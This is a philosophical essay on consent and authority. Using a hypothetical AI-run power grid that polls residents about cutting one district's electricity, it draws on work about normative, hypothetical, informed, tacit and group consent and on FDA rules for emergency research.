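Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, proposes that people can be under authority even if they refuse consent. By authority he means the moral power to require someone to do something by telling them to. On the traditional consent theory, nobody has this power over an adult who hasn't agreed to it, and a refusal always counts, however bad the reasons for it, even though agreement can fail to count if, for instance, it was extracted by threats. Estlund thinks a refusal can also fail to count. If it would be wrong for someone to refuse, they may be under authority just as if they had agreed, which he calls normative consent.

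Estlund's main example is a plane crash. A flight attendant trying to help the injured tells a passenger, Joe, that she needs him to do as she says. Joe would be wrong to refuse, and if refusing nevertheless freed him from her authority, he would have escaped a duty by being despicable. He is therefore under her authority whether he agrees or not, Estlund concludes, even when she makes a modest mistake, such as sending him for bandages when he correctly thinks finding fresh water should come first. She would also have this authority if she had never asked for his agreement, since his answer would have made no difference.

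One objection is that consent plays no part in this. The injured passengers and the attendant's training make it wrong for Joe to refuse, so perhaps those facts give the attendant authority directly. Estlund replies that whether someone ought to accept a new authority is a different question from whether that authority already exists. A passenger in your car who thinks you have no authority over her can still see that she would be wrong to refuse your reasonable requests about looking after the car. He grants that this is only part of an adequate reply. The two questions seem different, but in Joe's case it is hard to see what the duty to agree adds to the need for someone to take charge.

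He points out a limit to his theory that matters more here, which is that cancelling a refusal of authority "does not permit anyone to do anything", including giving the orders. It only gives the person a duty to obey if orders come. Refusals of other things often remain valid even when they are wrong. Suppose a friend who has lent you his car several times asks to borrow yours to go to the cinema, and you don't need it. You would be wrong to say no, but he still wouldn't be allowed to take it. It is even clearer that someone may not touch you if you refuse.

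Estlund allows exceptions. He thinks that if your flatmate never lets you play music, you may eventually play it anyway. He doesn't know exactly which cases qualify, but suggests it may matter that the music doesn't interfere with the flatmate's body or property. Cutting off electricity that a household has paid for seems more like taking the car than playing the stereo.

Under normative consent, too, the poll doesn't determine whether the grid system has authority over residents. If they would be wrong to reject its authority, they are subject to it even if all 2,000 vote no. If they may reasonably reject it, the agreement of 62 per cent doesn't bind the others.

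### What people would have agreed to

Another defence of premise 3 is that people who want something would have agreed to it if asked. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, collects cases where such hypothetical agreement seems to matter. A doctor gives a blood transfusion to an unconscious patient who would have accepted it. You hold someone back from an unstable bridge because you don't share a language and can't warn them in time.

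Philosophers have raised two objections to relying on hypothetical consent. The first is that giving consent means using a power, and a power has no effect until someone uses it. Enoch compares hypothetical consent to hypothetical water, which cannot relieve thirst. The second is that the reasons behind the imagined consent seem to justify the act without it. The patient would have agreed to the transfusion because she wants to live, but her wanting to live is already a reason to give it to her.

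Enoch answers the second objection by noting that the patient might have agreed out of fear of death, duty to her family or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor only needs to know that she would have agreed, not why. Similarly, a biologist can explain something by saying that a substance dissolves in water, without knowing which physical structure makes it soluble. Enoch also compares the patient with an unconscious Christian Scientist who would have refused on religious grounds. Even if both would benefit equally from the transfusion, treating one seems morally different from treating the other, and what each would have said explains the difference well.

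He accepts part of the first objection because he thinks consent protects both a person's ability to live by their deepest commitments, which he calls non-alienation, and their sovereignty, which is having the last say over certain decisions. If his daughter keeps the salt from him at dinner for the sake of his health, she threatens none of his deep commitments, but the decision was still his to make. Hypothetical consent can sometimes protect non-alienation, but not sovereignty, because the person never made the decision.

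Even a perfect poll would be an uncertain guide to non-alienation, since two residents can rank the options identically when one has a deep objection and the other a passing dislike. Sovereignty is the bigger problem. Enoch discusses Japa Pallikkathayil's example of an absent colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. Unlike the colleague, the residents can be reached, and a system that can message 2,000 people about their preferences can also ask for their permission. If 62 per cent would give it, that is no evidence that any particular person among the other 38 per cent would.

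AI could make far more precise predictions about each person. The Astral Codex Ten essay describes a scheme in which everyone trains an AI on their political views, and it votes as they would if they were better informed and had thousands of hours to spend. Each person can overrule the AI and vote directly. That option preserves at least some sovereignty. Without it, even an accurate prediction of what someone would decide would replace their decision.

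John Rawls had a related idea about whole societies, that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that this standard can settle the details of automated decisions. For example, reasonable people disagree about how many harmless defendants a crime-prediction system may wrongly label dangerous to catch more dangerous ones. They would also disagree about which district should lose its power, and a poll showing which side was larger wouldn't make the smaller side unreasonable.

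### Emergencies

Sometimes it seems right to act without anyone's permission. Suppose a fault will black out the whole city in four minutes, a hospital's backup generator has failed, and only the grid system can react in time. Cutting off one district would probably be right even though nobody there had agreed to it. The medical rule that protected the sinus patient also has limits, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it for cases without severe danger to third parties.

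The danger and the lack of time justify the cut in this case, and would do so even if most residents had told a pollster they opposed it. But not everything important is urgent. Estlund compares saving someone from drowning at sea with building a temple to the true god. The temple might be enormously valuable, but its builders couldn't order strangers to help, whereas a person organising the rescue plausibly could. So a developer can't call every delay an emergency just because it is sure its system will do a great deal of good.

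The poll was about power cuts on the hottest afternoons of the summer. Forecasters can usually predict a heatwave days ahead, and the system could have used the time taken by the poll to alert the city's engineers or ask the council for a decision. If a fault then left four minutes to act, the system might still be right to cut the district's power, but only for as long as the danger lasted.

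## Whether answering a poll is giving consent

The surgeon who straightened her patient's nose would have had his permission if he had signed a second form. Perhaps the 744 residents who tapped "yes" likewise gave the grid system permission, as well as information about what they wanted.

Philosophers call consent a normative power, an ability to change what other people owe us. In *Defective Normative Powers*, Renzo (2022) gives the example of someone who asks to borrow your car to catch a flight. Until you agree, they have a duty to you not to take it, and your agreement removes that duty. Taking the car could still be wrong for other reasons, such as if the trip is trivial and your family needs the car, but it no longer violates your right. In *The moral magic of consent*, Hurd (1996) says that we create obligations for ourselves by promising, whereas consenting creates rights for others.

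A yes in the poll is therefore consent to the cuts only if it releases the system from a duty to the person who gave it. The system has such a duty to people in the district, who pay for the electricity it would cut off. Someone across town has no right over the district's electricity, so they have nothing to waive. Suppose 150 of the 2,000 residents live in the district, and 60 of them said yes, 40 said no and 50 didn't reply. Then at most 60 of the 744 yes answers could be consent.

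### A state of mind or a message

Whether any of the 60 consented depends partly on what consent is. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, argue that it is an attitude, and that it changes what another person may do even if nobody else learns of it. They differ slightly over which attitude it is. According to Keiser (2022), in *The Case for Consent Pluralism*, Hurd thinks the consenter intends the other person to do the act, Alexander that she gives up her right to complain about it, and Westen that she acquiesces in it. In one of their examples, Jane wants Jim to come to her pool party and asks Ken to invite him. Ken tells Jim that he isn't welcome, but Jim comes anyway. Alexander, Hurd and Westen think Jim has Jane's consent, although he has good reason to believe he doesn't.

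Tom Dougherty argued in 2015 that consent always requires public behaviour, and that when the stakes are high the behaviour must communicate the consent. Smith (2024), in *Does morally valid consent require communication?*, explains that Dougherty's argument relies on accountability. If someone takes your car without permission, you should be able to confront them and expect them to make up for it. For that, each of you must believe that you didn't consent and that the other believes it too, and a private thought can't bring this about. Dougherty also compares consent with promising. Consent releases someone else from a duty, much as a promise places you under one, and nobody can make a promise to another person without communicating it. Defenders of the attitude view prefer a comparison with abandoning property, which they think an owner can do just by deciding to. Renzo objects that each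 side has picked a comparison that already assumes its own answer.

Alexander and his co-authors also object that Dougherty's view makes someone who acts on another person's real but unspoken willingness as guilty as someone who acts knowing the other person is unwilling. Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, replies that both act wrongly but not equally badly, just as theft and murder are both wrong but murder is worse. His cases are about sex, where he thinks acting without consent is much worse if it is also against the person's will. If the same holds for electricity cuts, a poll of the district could show how serious a wrong the cuts would be, even if it couldn't make them permissible.

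On the communication view, none of the 60 consented. Tapping "yes" is public behaviour, but the system had asked what it should do, so the tap communicated an opinion rather than permission. On the attitude view, a district resident who thought "yes, and that includes my flat" may well have acquiesced in Westen's sense. It is less clear that she gave up her right to complain, since someone who supports building a bypass can still expect the council to ask before routing it through his house. If consent is an attitude, the tap is also only evidence of it. Some of the 50 who never replied may have the attitude and some of the 60 may lack it, so the system can't tell which homes it has permission to cut off.

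Renzo takes a position between the two. He imagines seeing on a security camera that his estranged son is about to take money from his car, and deciding to let him have it so that the son won't be a thief. Renzo counts this as consent, though he expects some readers to disagree. But he thinks consent is defective when the person receiving it isn't sensitive to the consenter's state of mind, and that such a person may still owe an apology, compensation or an explanation. The grid system added up answers from the whole city and would have started the cuts even if nobody in the district had said yes, so on Renzo's view it could have at most defective consent from any of the 60.

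### The elements of informed consent

Medicine has the most detailed tests of whether an apparent yes counts. Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent: Meaning and Elements*, list seven elements, which the grid poll meets to very different degrees:

| Element | What it involves | The grid poll |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The person can understand and decide | Probably met by most adults, though the system couldn't tell if a child was holding the phone |
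| Voluntariness | Nobody else controls the decision | Probably met, with a doubt about who was asking |
| Disclosure | The person learns the material risks, benefits and alternatives | Not met |
| Recommendation | Someone proposes a plan | Met in outline |
| Understanding | The person grasps the information and the plan | Unknown, and unlikely without disclosure |
| Decision | The person chooses the plan | Doubtful, since residents chose an answer to a question about what the city's system should do |
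| Authorisation | The person permits someone to carry out the plan | Not met |

A resident's answer may not be voluntary, because the system asking the question also controls the electricity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a doctor who asks her own patient to join her study. The patient worries that his care will suffer if he declines, although she hasn't said so. If his fear is well founded, his consent is usually considered invalid. Even if it is groundless, many people doubt that his consent is valid, because the doctor has so much more power than he does. A resident might similarly wonder whether saying no would put her street next on the list.

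A subtler doubt is about where people's preferences come from. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew imagines that you offer him an ornament because your family punished you as a child whenever you wanted anything for yourself. You sincerely want him to have it, but he thinks it would still be somewhat wrong to take it. Residents of a district that the city had neglected for decades might volunteer just as sincerely to go without power.

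The poll fails more plainly on disclosure, because the question left out how long the cuts would last and how likely a blackout was. In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, Dougherty (2020) describes a physician who doesn't tell a patient that removing his prostate will make him sterile. The patient is unwilling to become sterile, but he signs the form and has the operation. Dougherty thinks the physician can't rely on that signature, because it resulted from the physician's failure in his duty to put the patient in a good position to decide. If the patient would have signed anyway, the omission would still be negligent but wouldn't invalidate his consent for this reason. On this test, the missing facts matter most for residents who would have said no if they had known them, and the system can't identify those residents either.

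Even full disclosure would not supply the authorisation in the table's last row. Doctors have sometimes overlooked the difference between disclosure and authorisation. Beauchamp and Faden cite a 1982 survey that asked American physicians what informed consent meant. Only 26 per cent mentioned the patient's permission, consent or agreement to treatment. Most seemed to think it meant explaining the patient's condition and the recommended treatment.

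Beauchamp and Faden argue that "informed consent" has two meanings. The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally authorises someone to do something, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from control by others. The second is whatever approval an institution's rules treat as effective. A thoughtful 15-year-old can autonomously authorise an operation without giving legally effective consent, while an adult who signs a hospital form unread may give only the second kind of consent.

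The grid poll wasn't effective consent either, since no rule gave the answers any effect. The city could pass a rule that a tap on "yes" counts as a customer's agreement to power cuts. The system's operators would then know when they could legally proceed, but nobody's tap would be more thoughtful or intentional. Beauchamp and Faden think institutions should judge their consent rules against the standard of autonomous authorisation, while also allowing for costs and efficiency. A rule that retroactively turned opinions into permissions would do badly by that standard, even if it saved time and money.

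### Giving an opinion and giving permission

Holding a poll to medical standards may seem unfair, since many real patients don't meet them. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, defend a much less demanding account of what a consenter must understand. They describe Miguel, a cancer patient who agrees to join an early vaccine trial after his oncologist explains the risks. A week later she asks whether he is worried about them. "Risks?" he says, and tells her he is sure it's safe because she is a doctor. On many accounts, the validity of Miguel's consent is doubtful. But Millum and Bromwich require him to understand only that he is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is being asked to consent to.

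Knowing what one is consenting to means sharing the other person's understanding of which rights will change. In one example, a doctor asks a patient, "May I draw your blood?" He knows that she is an artist in her spare time, thinks she wants to sketch it, and agrees. He has not given her permission to put a needle in his arm. But if he understands that she will insert a needle and remove some blood, he can consent without knowing the needle's exact width or what happens to his cells.

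By this standard, the grid system didn't need to teach residents about transformers. The problem is that they didn't know they were giving consent. Millum and Bromwich point out that if Daria thinks she is asking Ezra for a kiss, and he thinks she is asking whether he is warm enough, his yes isn't even an attempt at consent. Residents who believed they were giving an opinion were in Ezra's position. They also couldn't have known how to refuse, because nobody had told them that tapping "no" would keep their own lights on, or what would happen if they ignored the message.

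Answering a poll doesn't become consent when the respondent is better informed. If a kidney surgeon is surveyed about whether healthy people should donate a kidney to a stranger, she may know the risks better than almost anyone, have thought about the question for years, and say yes, but her answer doesn't permit anyone to remove her kidney. Similarly, a retired network engineer who lives in the district might know exactly how long the cuts would last and which streets would lose power, and might sincerely recommend them. The city would do well to read his expert opinion, but he would not have waived his right to electricity.

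Raz defines consent more broadly than some, but even his definition, quoted in *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, requires the consenter to believe that what she does will change another person's rights or duties. She needn't want the change.

### Asking people to authorise the cuts

The obvious remedy is to ask, "Do you authorise this system to cut the power to your district on the hottest afternoons?" Residents who took the words seriously would then know they were giving or refusing permission. Some might change their answers, since it is easier to recommend a sacrifice than to agree to make one. Others, used to tapping "I agree" on software terms they haven't read, might not notice the difference. Still, the new wording would fix the most basic fault, and the system could add the missing disclosure in a few sentences.

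The permission would still need limits. Consent to a doctor drawing your blood doesn't allow anyone else to stick a needle in your arm and, as Millum and Bromwich add, it doesn't allow the doctor to hug you. Permission for this system to cut the power this summer wouldn't obviously cover a replacement system next summer, or a contractor that took over the grid. The two sides may also understand the permission differently. Millum and Bromwich hold, drawing on the philosopher Jennifer Saul, that people successfully communicate only what the speaker meant and the listener also took her to mean. If the system meant a six-hour outage and a resident reasonably assumed half an hour, she has not clearly agreed to the rest.

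People who consent can usually change their minds. Participants in medical research may withdraw at any point, and the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that people may be unable to sign away some rights to revoke consent, such as the right to revoke consent to an intrusion on one's body. Electricity is different, because a customer could probably bind herself for a season by contract. But the contract would have to say so, and a resident whose baby arrives in July would want to know whether she could get out of it. A poll normally closes once the pollster has counted the answers, and if the answers were anonymous, the system couldn't find hers to cancel it.

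Most of the people answering would be authorising something on another person's behalf, and this is the hardest defect to repair. Changing the verb in the question doesn't give a resident across town any more right to the district's electricity than the nine households had to their neighbour's garden. The same problem can arise within a single home. If the message goes to the person who pays the bill, they may be answering for a lodger who keeps insulin in the fridge. In medicine, some people can consent for others, but only under rules about who may do so and when, for example if a patient can no longer decide and has named a proxy.

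Individual consent could still be enough if the 60 willing residents had remote-controlled switches. The system could then ask each of them for permission, record the terms and cut off only their homes. It wouldn't need a majority, and the other 684 yes answers would be irrelevant. On a shared cable, however, it couldn't cut off the 60 without also cutting off the 40 who had refused and the 50 who had said nothing. It would need a further reason why the willing residents' answers should count for their neighbours, which is a question about group consent.

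### Whether taking part is consent

Perhaps people consent by taking part in a collective decision, whichever answer they give. Most people who vote for the losing side in an election put up with the winner, and one might think they agreed to do so by voting. If so, the grid system would have the consent of all 1,200 people who replied, including the 456 who said no.

In *Why Voting Does Not Imply Consenting*, Ramelet (2020) argues that even voting in an election does not imply consent. She defines political consent as a citizen's inner acceptance of the power that rulers and fellow citizens have over her, and shows that people vote for reasons that may have little to do with acceptance. In 2017, many French voters said they chose Emmanuel Macron only to keep out Marine Le Pen. Some people vote for a party they don't support to send a warning to the one they do. Others accept elections in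 general but think a particular candidate should never have been allowed to stand. Ramelet concludes that we can find out what voters meant only by asking them.

She is equally cautious about non-voters. In a study of the 1999 Swiss election that she cites, about 10 per cent of them had high trust in politicians and institutions. Another 33 per cent had no interest in politics and distrusted the current leaders, but were generally satisfied with democracy. A further 7 per cent were dissatisfied with democracy as well. The 800 residents who ignored the grid poll could be just as varied.

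The philosopher Peter Singer argues that voting amounts to what he calls quasi-consent, meaning that voters have a duty to accept the result even if they didn't actually consent to it. Ramelet reports his argument that voting would be pointless if nobody ever accepted the outcome. She replies that this attributes to voters an attitude they ought to have if they were consistent, but consent depends on the attitude they actually have. She adds that the argument loses its appeal in a bitterly divided country, where some voters may think the winner is dangerous.

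I think Singer's argument has more force than Ramelet allows, but it doesn't extend to the grid poll. An election would be pointless if everyone ignored the result, because its purpose is to settle who governs. An opinion poll is useful even if it settles nothing, because it shows people what others think. Someone can therefore answer one and reject the result without being inconsistent.

According to an older argument, people can consent without answering anything. John Locke held that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there or travels on its roads tacitly consents to its government. A modern follower might say that anyone who uses the city's electricity has agreed to the way the city manages it. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, accepts that tacit consent exists but thinks Locke was wrong about what counts as giving it. In his example, a chairman tells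 his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections, and the members agree by saying nothing.

Simmons argues that silence is consent in the boardroom because the situation meets five conditions. The members know that the chairman is asking for their consent. They have a reasonable time to object and know how to do it. They know when that time ends. Objecting is easy, and it doesn't have terrible consequences for the person who objects. The 50 silent residents of the district could have objected easily by tapping "no", and probably without much risk. But they had no reason to think that the system was asking for their consent, the question had no deadline, and some of them may never have seen it.

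Simmons thinks Locke confused signs of consent, which express an intention to consent, with acts that may create similar duties in another way. Someone who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's decisions without having agreed to. Simmons would explain that duty by fairness to the other players or by the benefits of the game, and he thinks people who enjoy a government's protection may have duties for similar reasons. Quasi-consent looks like a duty of this kind. Customers of a grid might owe something in return for a reliable supply, such as not running heavy machinery during a shortage. But that duty would come from using the grid, so customers who answered the poll would owe no more than those who ignored it.

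Simmons also separates consent as an attitude from consent as an act. In his view, a spy who swears allegiance with his fingers crossed has consented, though he feels no approval, while a contented citizen who has never agreed to anything has not. Ramelet would disagree about both, because for her consent is the attitude. If she is right, a well-designed survey of whether residents accept the system's power over their electricity could measure their consent, though not create it. If Simmons is right, the survey would measure approval, and the city would still have to ask for consent. Simmons's view seems better for the right to cut off a particular home, because a customer can think highly of her electricity company without having signed anything.

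Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, defends Locke by reading tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that someone has actually consented, which contrary evidence can rebut. This is more plausible than saying that everyone on the roads has consented whether they know it or not. But the grid system could hardly presume the consent of the 40 district residents who had just said no, and it could easily ask the rest. Jeremy Bentham mocked looser versions of the idea, such as the claim that the whole kingdom gives its "virtual consent" to the laws. He imagined Muley Ishmael, the ruler of Morocco, assuring his people that they too obeyed only laws with their virtual consent, because he had made all the laws as their virtual representative.

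### Why a no can count for more than a yes

So far the 40 refusals have mattered only because they show that not everyone agreed. They may deserve more weight than the 60 yes answers, even though the people who refused knew no more about the cuts than those who said yes.

Medicine treats a patient's yes and no differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a patient who needs safe, urgent surgery to prevent a moderate disability but refuses it because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact, and there is no time to correct him. His refusal is uninformed and so not an autonomous decision, but current practice still forbids strapping him to the bed and operating. If a similar misunderstanding had led him to say yes, a surgeon who knew about it couldn't simply have relied on his answer.

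Some philosophers think forced treatment would be legitimate in a case like this because the refusal isn't fully the patient's own. Those who disagree can appeal to Enoch's idea of sovereignty, that people keep the final say over their bodies even when they use it badly. The way consent works offers a simpler explanation. The surgeon already has a duty not to cut into the patient. The patient's consent has to remove that duty, so it matters whether he knew what he was doing when he gave it. Refusal, silence, a shrug or a misunderstanding would all leave the duty in place.

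The same is true of the 40 refusals in the district. Perhaps some residents misread the question, some were annoyed with the council, and some only meant that the plan was bad. The system still lacks their permission, as it did before it asked. Unlike silence, their answers give it a reason to think they would refuse if asked properly, so it can't carry on in the hope that nobody minds.

Even so, a hostile poll isn't always a veto. People across town can neither permit nor forbid the cuts by answering a poll. If a woman in the district agrees to let the company switch off her air conditioner, her neighbours can't cancel the agreement by disapproving of it. A refusal also doesn't block an act that never needed consent. Changing a speed limit can affect more lives than most operations, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that nobody expects the authorities to get each citizen's agreement. If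 the council already had a lawful power to order the cuts, the 40 refusals would be a reason to reconsider, and perhaps to compensate people, but they wouldn't remove that power.

A defender of the cuts could object that this favours doing nothing, since people elsewhere in the city didn't agree to a blackout either, and some of them own ventilators too. The objection is fair, but it justifies the cuts by the harm they prevent, as in an emergency, and not by the 60 yes answers.

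The asymmetry is between permitting and refusing, whether people do so by answering yes or no. If the system had asked, "Should the district keep its power on the hottest afternoons?", the 40 refusals would have been yes answers. The 684 people outside the district who gave permission would have answered no, but they would still have been giving away someone else's electricity.

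## Consent by a group: how many must agree, and who can block

The 60 willing residents of the district share a cable with 40 neighbours who refused the cuts and 50 who never replied. If the system needed everyone's agreement, any one of those 90 could keep the power on. If it needed agreement from only a majority of the city, it could cut off the same district every summer for as long as the rest of the city outnumbered the district.

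Groups sometimes give permission over a member's objection. When the owners of a block of flats vote for a new roof, an owner who voted no has to put up with the scaffolding because she bought her flat under rules that let the others decide. Nobody in the grid poll had accepted a rule like that. A defender of the cuts would have to say how many residents must agree and when a minority can still block the plan.

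*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical theory of group consent. In its model, each person ranks the options and also reports which of them she finds acceptable. The ranking alone doesn't show this, because a resident who ranks the cuts second of four may be quite happy with them or may find only her first choice tolerable. A rule then turns everyone's reports into a list of the options that have what the paper calls societal consent. The list can contain every option or none, and someone chooses from it later. One of the paper's examples is an autonomous energy grid, whose operators have to decide which actions the system may take without human approval.

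### Three reasons to exclude an option

The simplest reason to exclude an option is that too few people accept it. Under an approval threshold, an option passes if at least a share α of the group accepts it. Dong and colleagues leave α open, suggesting that some decisions need 90 per cent and that 40 per cent may be enough for others. They prove that threshold rules are the only ones that meet four conditions. The rule must treat all people alike, treat two options alike if everybody values them equally, never drop an option because one more person has accepted it, and assess each option independently of the others.

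Judging each option alone has a cost. If 38 people in 100 reject a plan, a threshold can't distinguish 38 scattered people with mild, unrelated complaints from 38 neighbours who all think it is the worst thing the city could do to them. A second reason to exclude an option is therefore that it would impose a disproportionate cost on a united minority. Dong and colleagues capture this with a rule called the disapproval veto core, which adapts a principle that Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981. A group of people S blocks an option if nobody in S accepts it and

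share of the options that everyone in S prefers to it > 1 − |S|/*n*,

where |S| is the number of people in the group. Ten people in 100 can block an option only if they all prefer more than 90 per cent of the list to it. Sixty people need to agree on just over 40 per cent of the list.

The third reason is that a decisively better option exists. If there is at least one option that everyone accepts, Dong and colleagues would exclude every option that anyone rejects. If there is no such option, they compare the options in pairs, counting only people who accept one and reject the other, or who reject both but prefer one. These comparisons can run in a circle, like the earlier votes on power cuts, factories and blackouts, so the rule keeps any option that beats or ties with each of the others, directly or through a chain of comparisons.

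### Thirty objectors in a hundred

Suppose the grid system polls 100 residents on four options: cutting power to one district, rotating shorter cuts around the city, paying factories to close, and risking a blackout. Sixty-two accept cutting power to the one district. The 30 who live there reject that option and rank it last. The other eight live elsewhere and also reject it, but they rank it third, above risking a blackout.

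The cut passes with a threshold of 50 per cent but fails under the veto core. The 30 people who prefer all three other options can block it, because those options are three quarters of the list, and 0.75 is greater than 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. Twenty-six people with that preference would have been enough, but 25 would not, because they would have needed more than 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Adding the eight other objectors doesn't make a stronger block. All 38 people who reject the cut agree on only two better options, and 0.50 is less than 1 − 0.38 = 0.62, so they can't block it as a single group.

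Dong and colleagues also describe the rule as a game in which everyone gets an equal amount of blocking power. Here each resident can use almost a hundredth of the total, and excluding one of the four options takes a quarter, so 25 residents fall just short and 26 have enough.

The veto core has a gap, though. Most people may reject an option and still be unable to block it because they disagree about what would be better. Doubling everyone's budget would close the gap, but then 13 people could block the cut in this example. Dong and colleagues prefer a version called the approval-weighted veto core, which compares the size of a group with the number of people who accept the option. If *s* people accept it, a group S that rejects it can block it when

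|S|/*s* > 1 − share of the options that everyone in S prefers to it.

The 30 objectors score 30/62, or about 0.48, and they need a score above 0.25 to block the cut. Sixteen objectors would have been enough. If everyone else in the city had accepted the cut, blocking it would have taken 21. An option that fewer than half of the people accept always fails, because the people who reject it outnumber those who accept it, which makes |S|/*s* greater than one.

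### Who writes the list

Under both versions, a minority's power to block depends heavily on the number of options. The table shows how many of the 100 residents must both reject the cut and rank it last to block it when 62 accept it.

| Options on the list | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51 | 32 |
| 3 | 34 | 21 |
| 4 | 26 | 16 |
| 5 | 21 | 13 |
| 10 | 11 | 7 |

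The original grid poll had two options, cutting the power or not. On a yes-or-no question, the basic veto core gives a minority no protection. The weighted version in effect requires at least two-thirds to say yes. The poll would have failed that test even if every yes meant that the person accepted the cuts, because only 62% said yes (744 people, against 456 who said no).

Whoever writes the list of options can therefore change the outcome without changing anyone's preferences. If the system adds a fifth option, cutting off the district all day, the 30 objectors rank the afternoon cuts fourth out of five. They then prefer only 60 per cent of the options to the afternoon cuts, so they can no longer block those cuts under the basic veto core. They can still block the all-day cut, but nobody was seriously proposing it. The weighted version holds up better in this case, because 0.48 is still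 more than the 0.40 the objectors would need.

Residents can also manipulate these rules. Thirty people who mildly dislike the cuts could all rank them last to make sure of blocking them. Dong and colleagues assume honest answers and leave strategic answers to later work.

### The rules on real and artificial data

Dong and colleagues tried their rules on five datasets. One contained 319 cases in which people had ranked four AI-generated answers to an ethical question and could flag any of them as unacceptable. The others were 600 artificial elections, nine surveys on real political elections, 60 cases built from a survey about who should receive a donated kidney, and 60 built from the Moral Machine, a project that collected people's judgements on dilemmas for self-driving cars.

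In 50 of the 319 AI cases, 115 of the artificial elections and 37 of the 60 kidney cases, a 50 per cent threshold passed at least one option that the basic veto core would have blocked. This happened in none of the political or Moral Machine cases. Conversely, in every political, kidney and Moral Machine case, the veto core passed at least one option that fewer than half of the people approved of. In the median political case, 4 per cent of voters approved of the least popular option it passed.

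The approval-weighted version had neither fault in any dataset, as the proofs guaranteed. But when everyone approved of one option, this version usually passed less popular options too. Adding the pairwise comparisons removed those options and made the rule much stricter. In the kidney cases, the stricter rule typically left little more than one option out of 100.

So the rules disagree often enough for the choice between them to matter. But the experiments didn't test whether anyone had consented. In the kidney data, the researchers treated a person as approving of a recipient if a score calculated from that person's stated priorities was positive. That may be a sensible way to predict approval, but a person can't waive a right by having a positive score.

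### From acceptance to permission

The theory assumes that the legitimacy of a set of options ultimately depends on how well it represents and respects the input of the people it affects. If that is right, adding up individual acceptances fairly can produce legitimacy. Dong and colleagues state this assumption but don't argue for it, and the case of the nine households who wanted their neighbour's garden is a problem for it. Suppose the street has four possible sites for a playground. The tenth household ranks its own garden last, so it prefers the other three sites, or 75 per cent of the list. To block the plan, one household in ten would need to prefer more than 90 per cent. The weighted version passes the plan too, since 1/9 is less than 0.25. Both rules protect a minority in proportion to its size, but the tenth household's claim to its garden doesn't depend on how many neighbours it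 has.

Dong and colleagues also note that readers can substitute "approval" for "consent" without misinterpreting the paper. The difference matters for the grid system because a resident can find the cuts acceptable as a policy without releasing anyone from the duty to supply her flat. The theory is more convincing as a test for ruling proposals out, since someone still needs the authority to carry out a plan that passes. If a plan fails, the city can use the rule to identify the people whose objections blocked it and talk to them.

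A defender could reply that nobody can run a shared cable by collecting individual waivers, so a fair rule for adding up acceptances is the best a city can do. That is a good reason for a city to adopt such a rule, but it would have to settle the rule, α and the list of options before the poll. Otherwise, the system could pick a rule that produced a particular answer.

### Consulting a community about emergency research

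American regulators have had to decide how much weight to give a community's opinion when individuals can't consent. Since 1996, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed researchers to test some emergency treatments without consent, for example on patients who are unconscious after a cardiac arrest. The condition must be life-threatening, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the study must offer patients a prospect of direct benefit. There must also be too little time to get consent from the patient or someone who can legally give it for them.

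Before starting an emergency trial that may enroll patients without their consent, researchers must consult both the community where the trial will take place and the community the patients will come from. In *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements for Emergency Research* (2011), the FDA explains that the first is usually a hospital, city or region, and the second is the people at higher risk of ending up in the study. To identify those people, researchers might look up the last 50 to 100 patients who came to the emergency room with the condition being studied.

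This consultation gives people like the future patients a chance to hear about the study and comment on it, and it informs the ethics board that decides whether the study goes ahead. The FDA says it isn't "community consent". A community can't agree on behalf of its members, and consulting it can't replace a person's own consent. Even institutions that apply the rules can blur this distinction. Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E* describes the arrangement as one in which "in essence the community 'consents'".

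Most researchers running emergency trials without informed consent consult communities partly by survey, but the FDA hasn't specified how much approval is enough. *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials* (Feldman, Hey and colleagues, 2019) combines survey data from 27 trials, with 42,448 respondents. In those surveys, 86.5 per cent would accept the study in their community, 73.0 per cent would be willing to take part themselves, 68.6 per cent would be willing for a relative to take part, and 58.4 per cent approved of research without consent in principle. The number of people who answered each question varied, which may explain some of the gap. Still, only the first question would have met an 80 per cent threshold.

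The surveys also tended to underrepresent the groups most likely to become patients. African Americans were 29 per cent of patients of known race in American trials, but less than 17 per cent of American survey respondents of known race. Men were 66 per cent of patients and 43 per cent of respondents. Feldman and colleagues found lower approval in surveys with larger shares of African Americans and men, so the reported approval rates are probably higher than approval among those at risk.

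A majority's preference is also weak evidence of what a particular person would want. *Interactive Media-Based Approach for an Exception From Informed Consent Trial Involving Patients* describes a survey of 17,206 people about a trauma trial. Of the respondents, 60.6 per cent would have wanted to be enrolled, 15.2 per cent would not, and 21.1 per cent didn't know. A paramedic can't tell which of these answers an unconscious patient would have given.

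The FDA's rules also require researchers to try to reach someone who can legally consent for that patient or, failing that, a relative, who may object. As soon as feasible, they must tell the patient or family about the study, including that the patient can leave it. The FDA encourages ways of opting out in advance, such as a medical bracelet, but doesn't require them. The ethics board can exclude a group that objects, such as a religious sect, or keep the study out of a community altogether. It can also approve the study despite objections, if it records its reasons.

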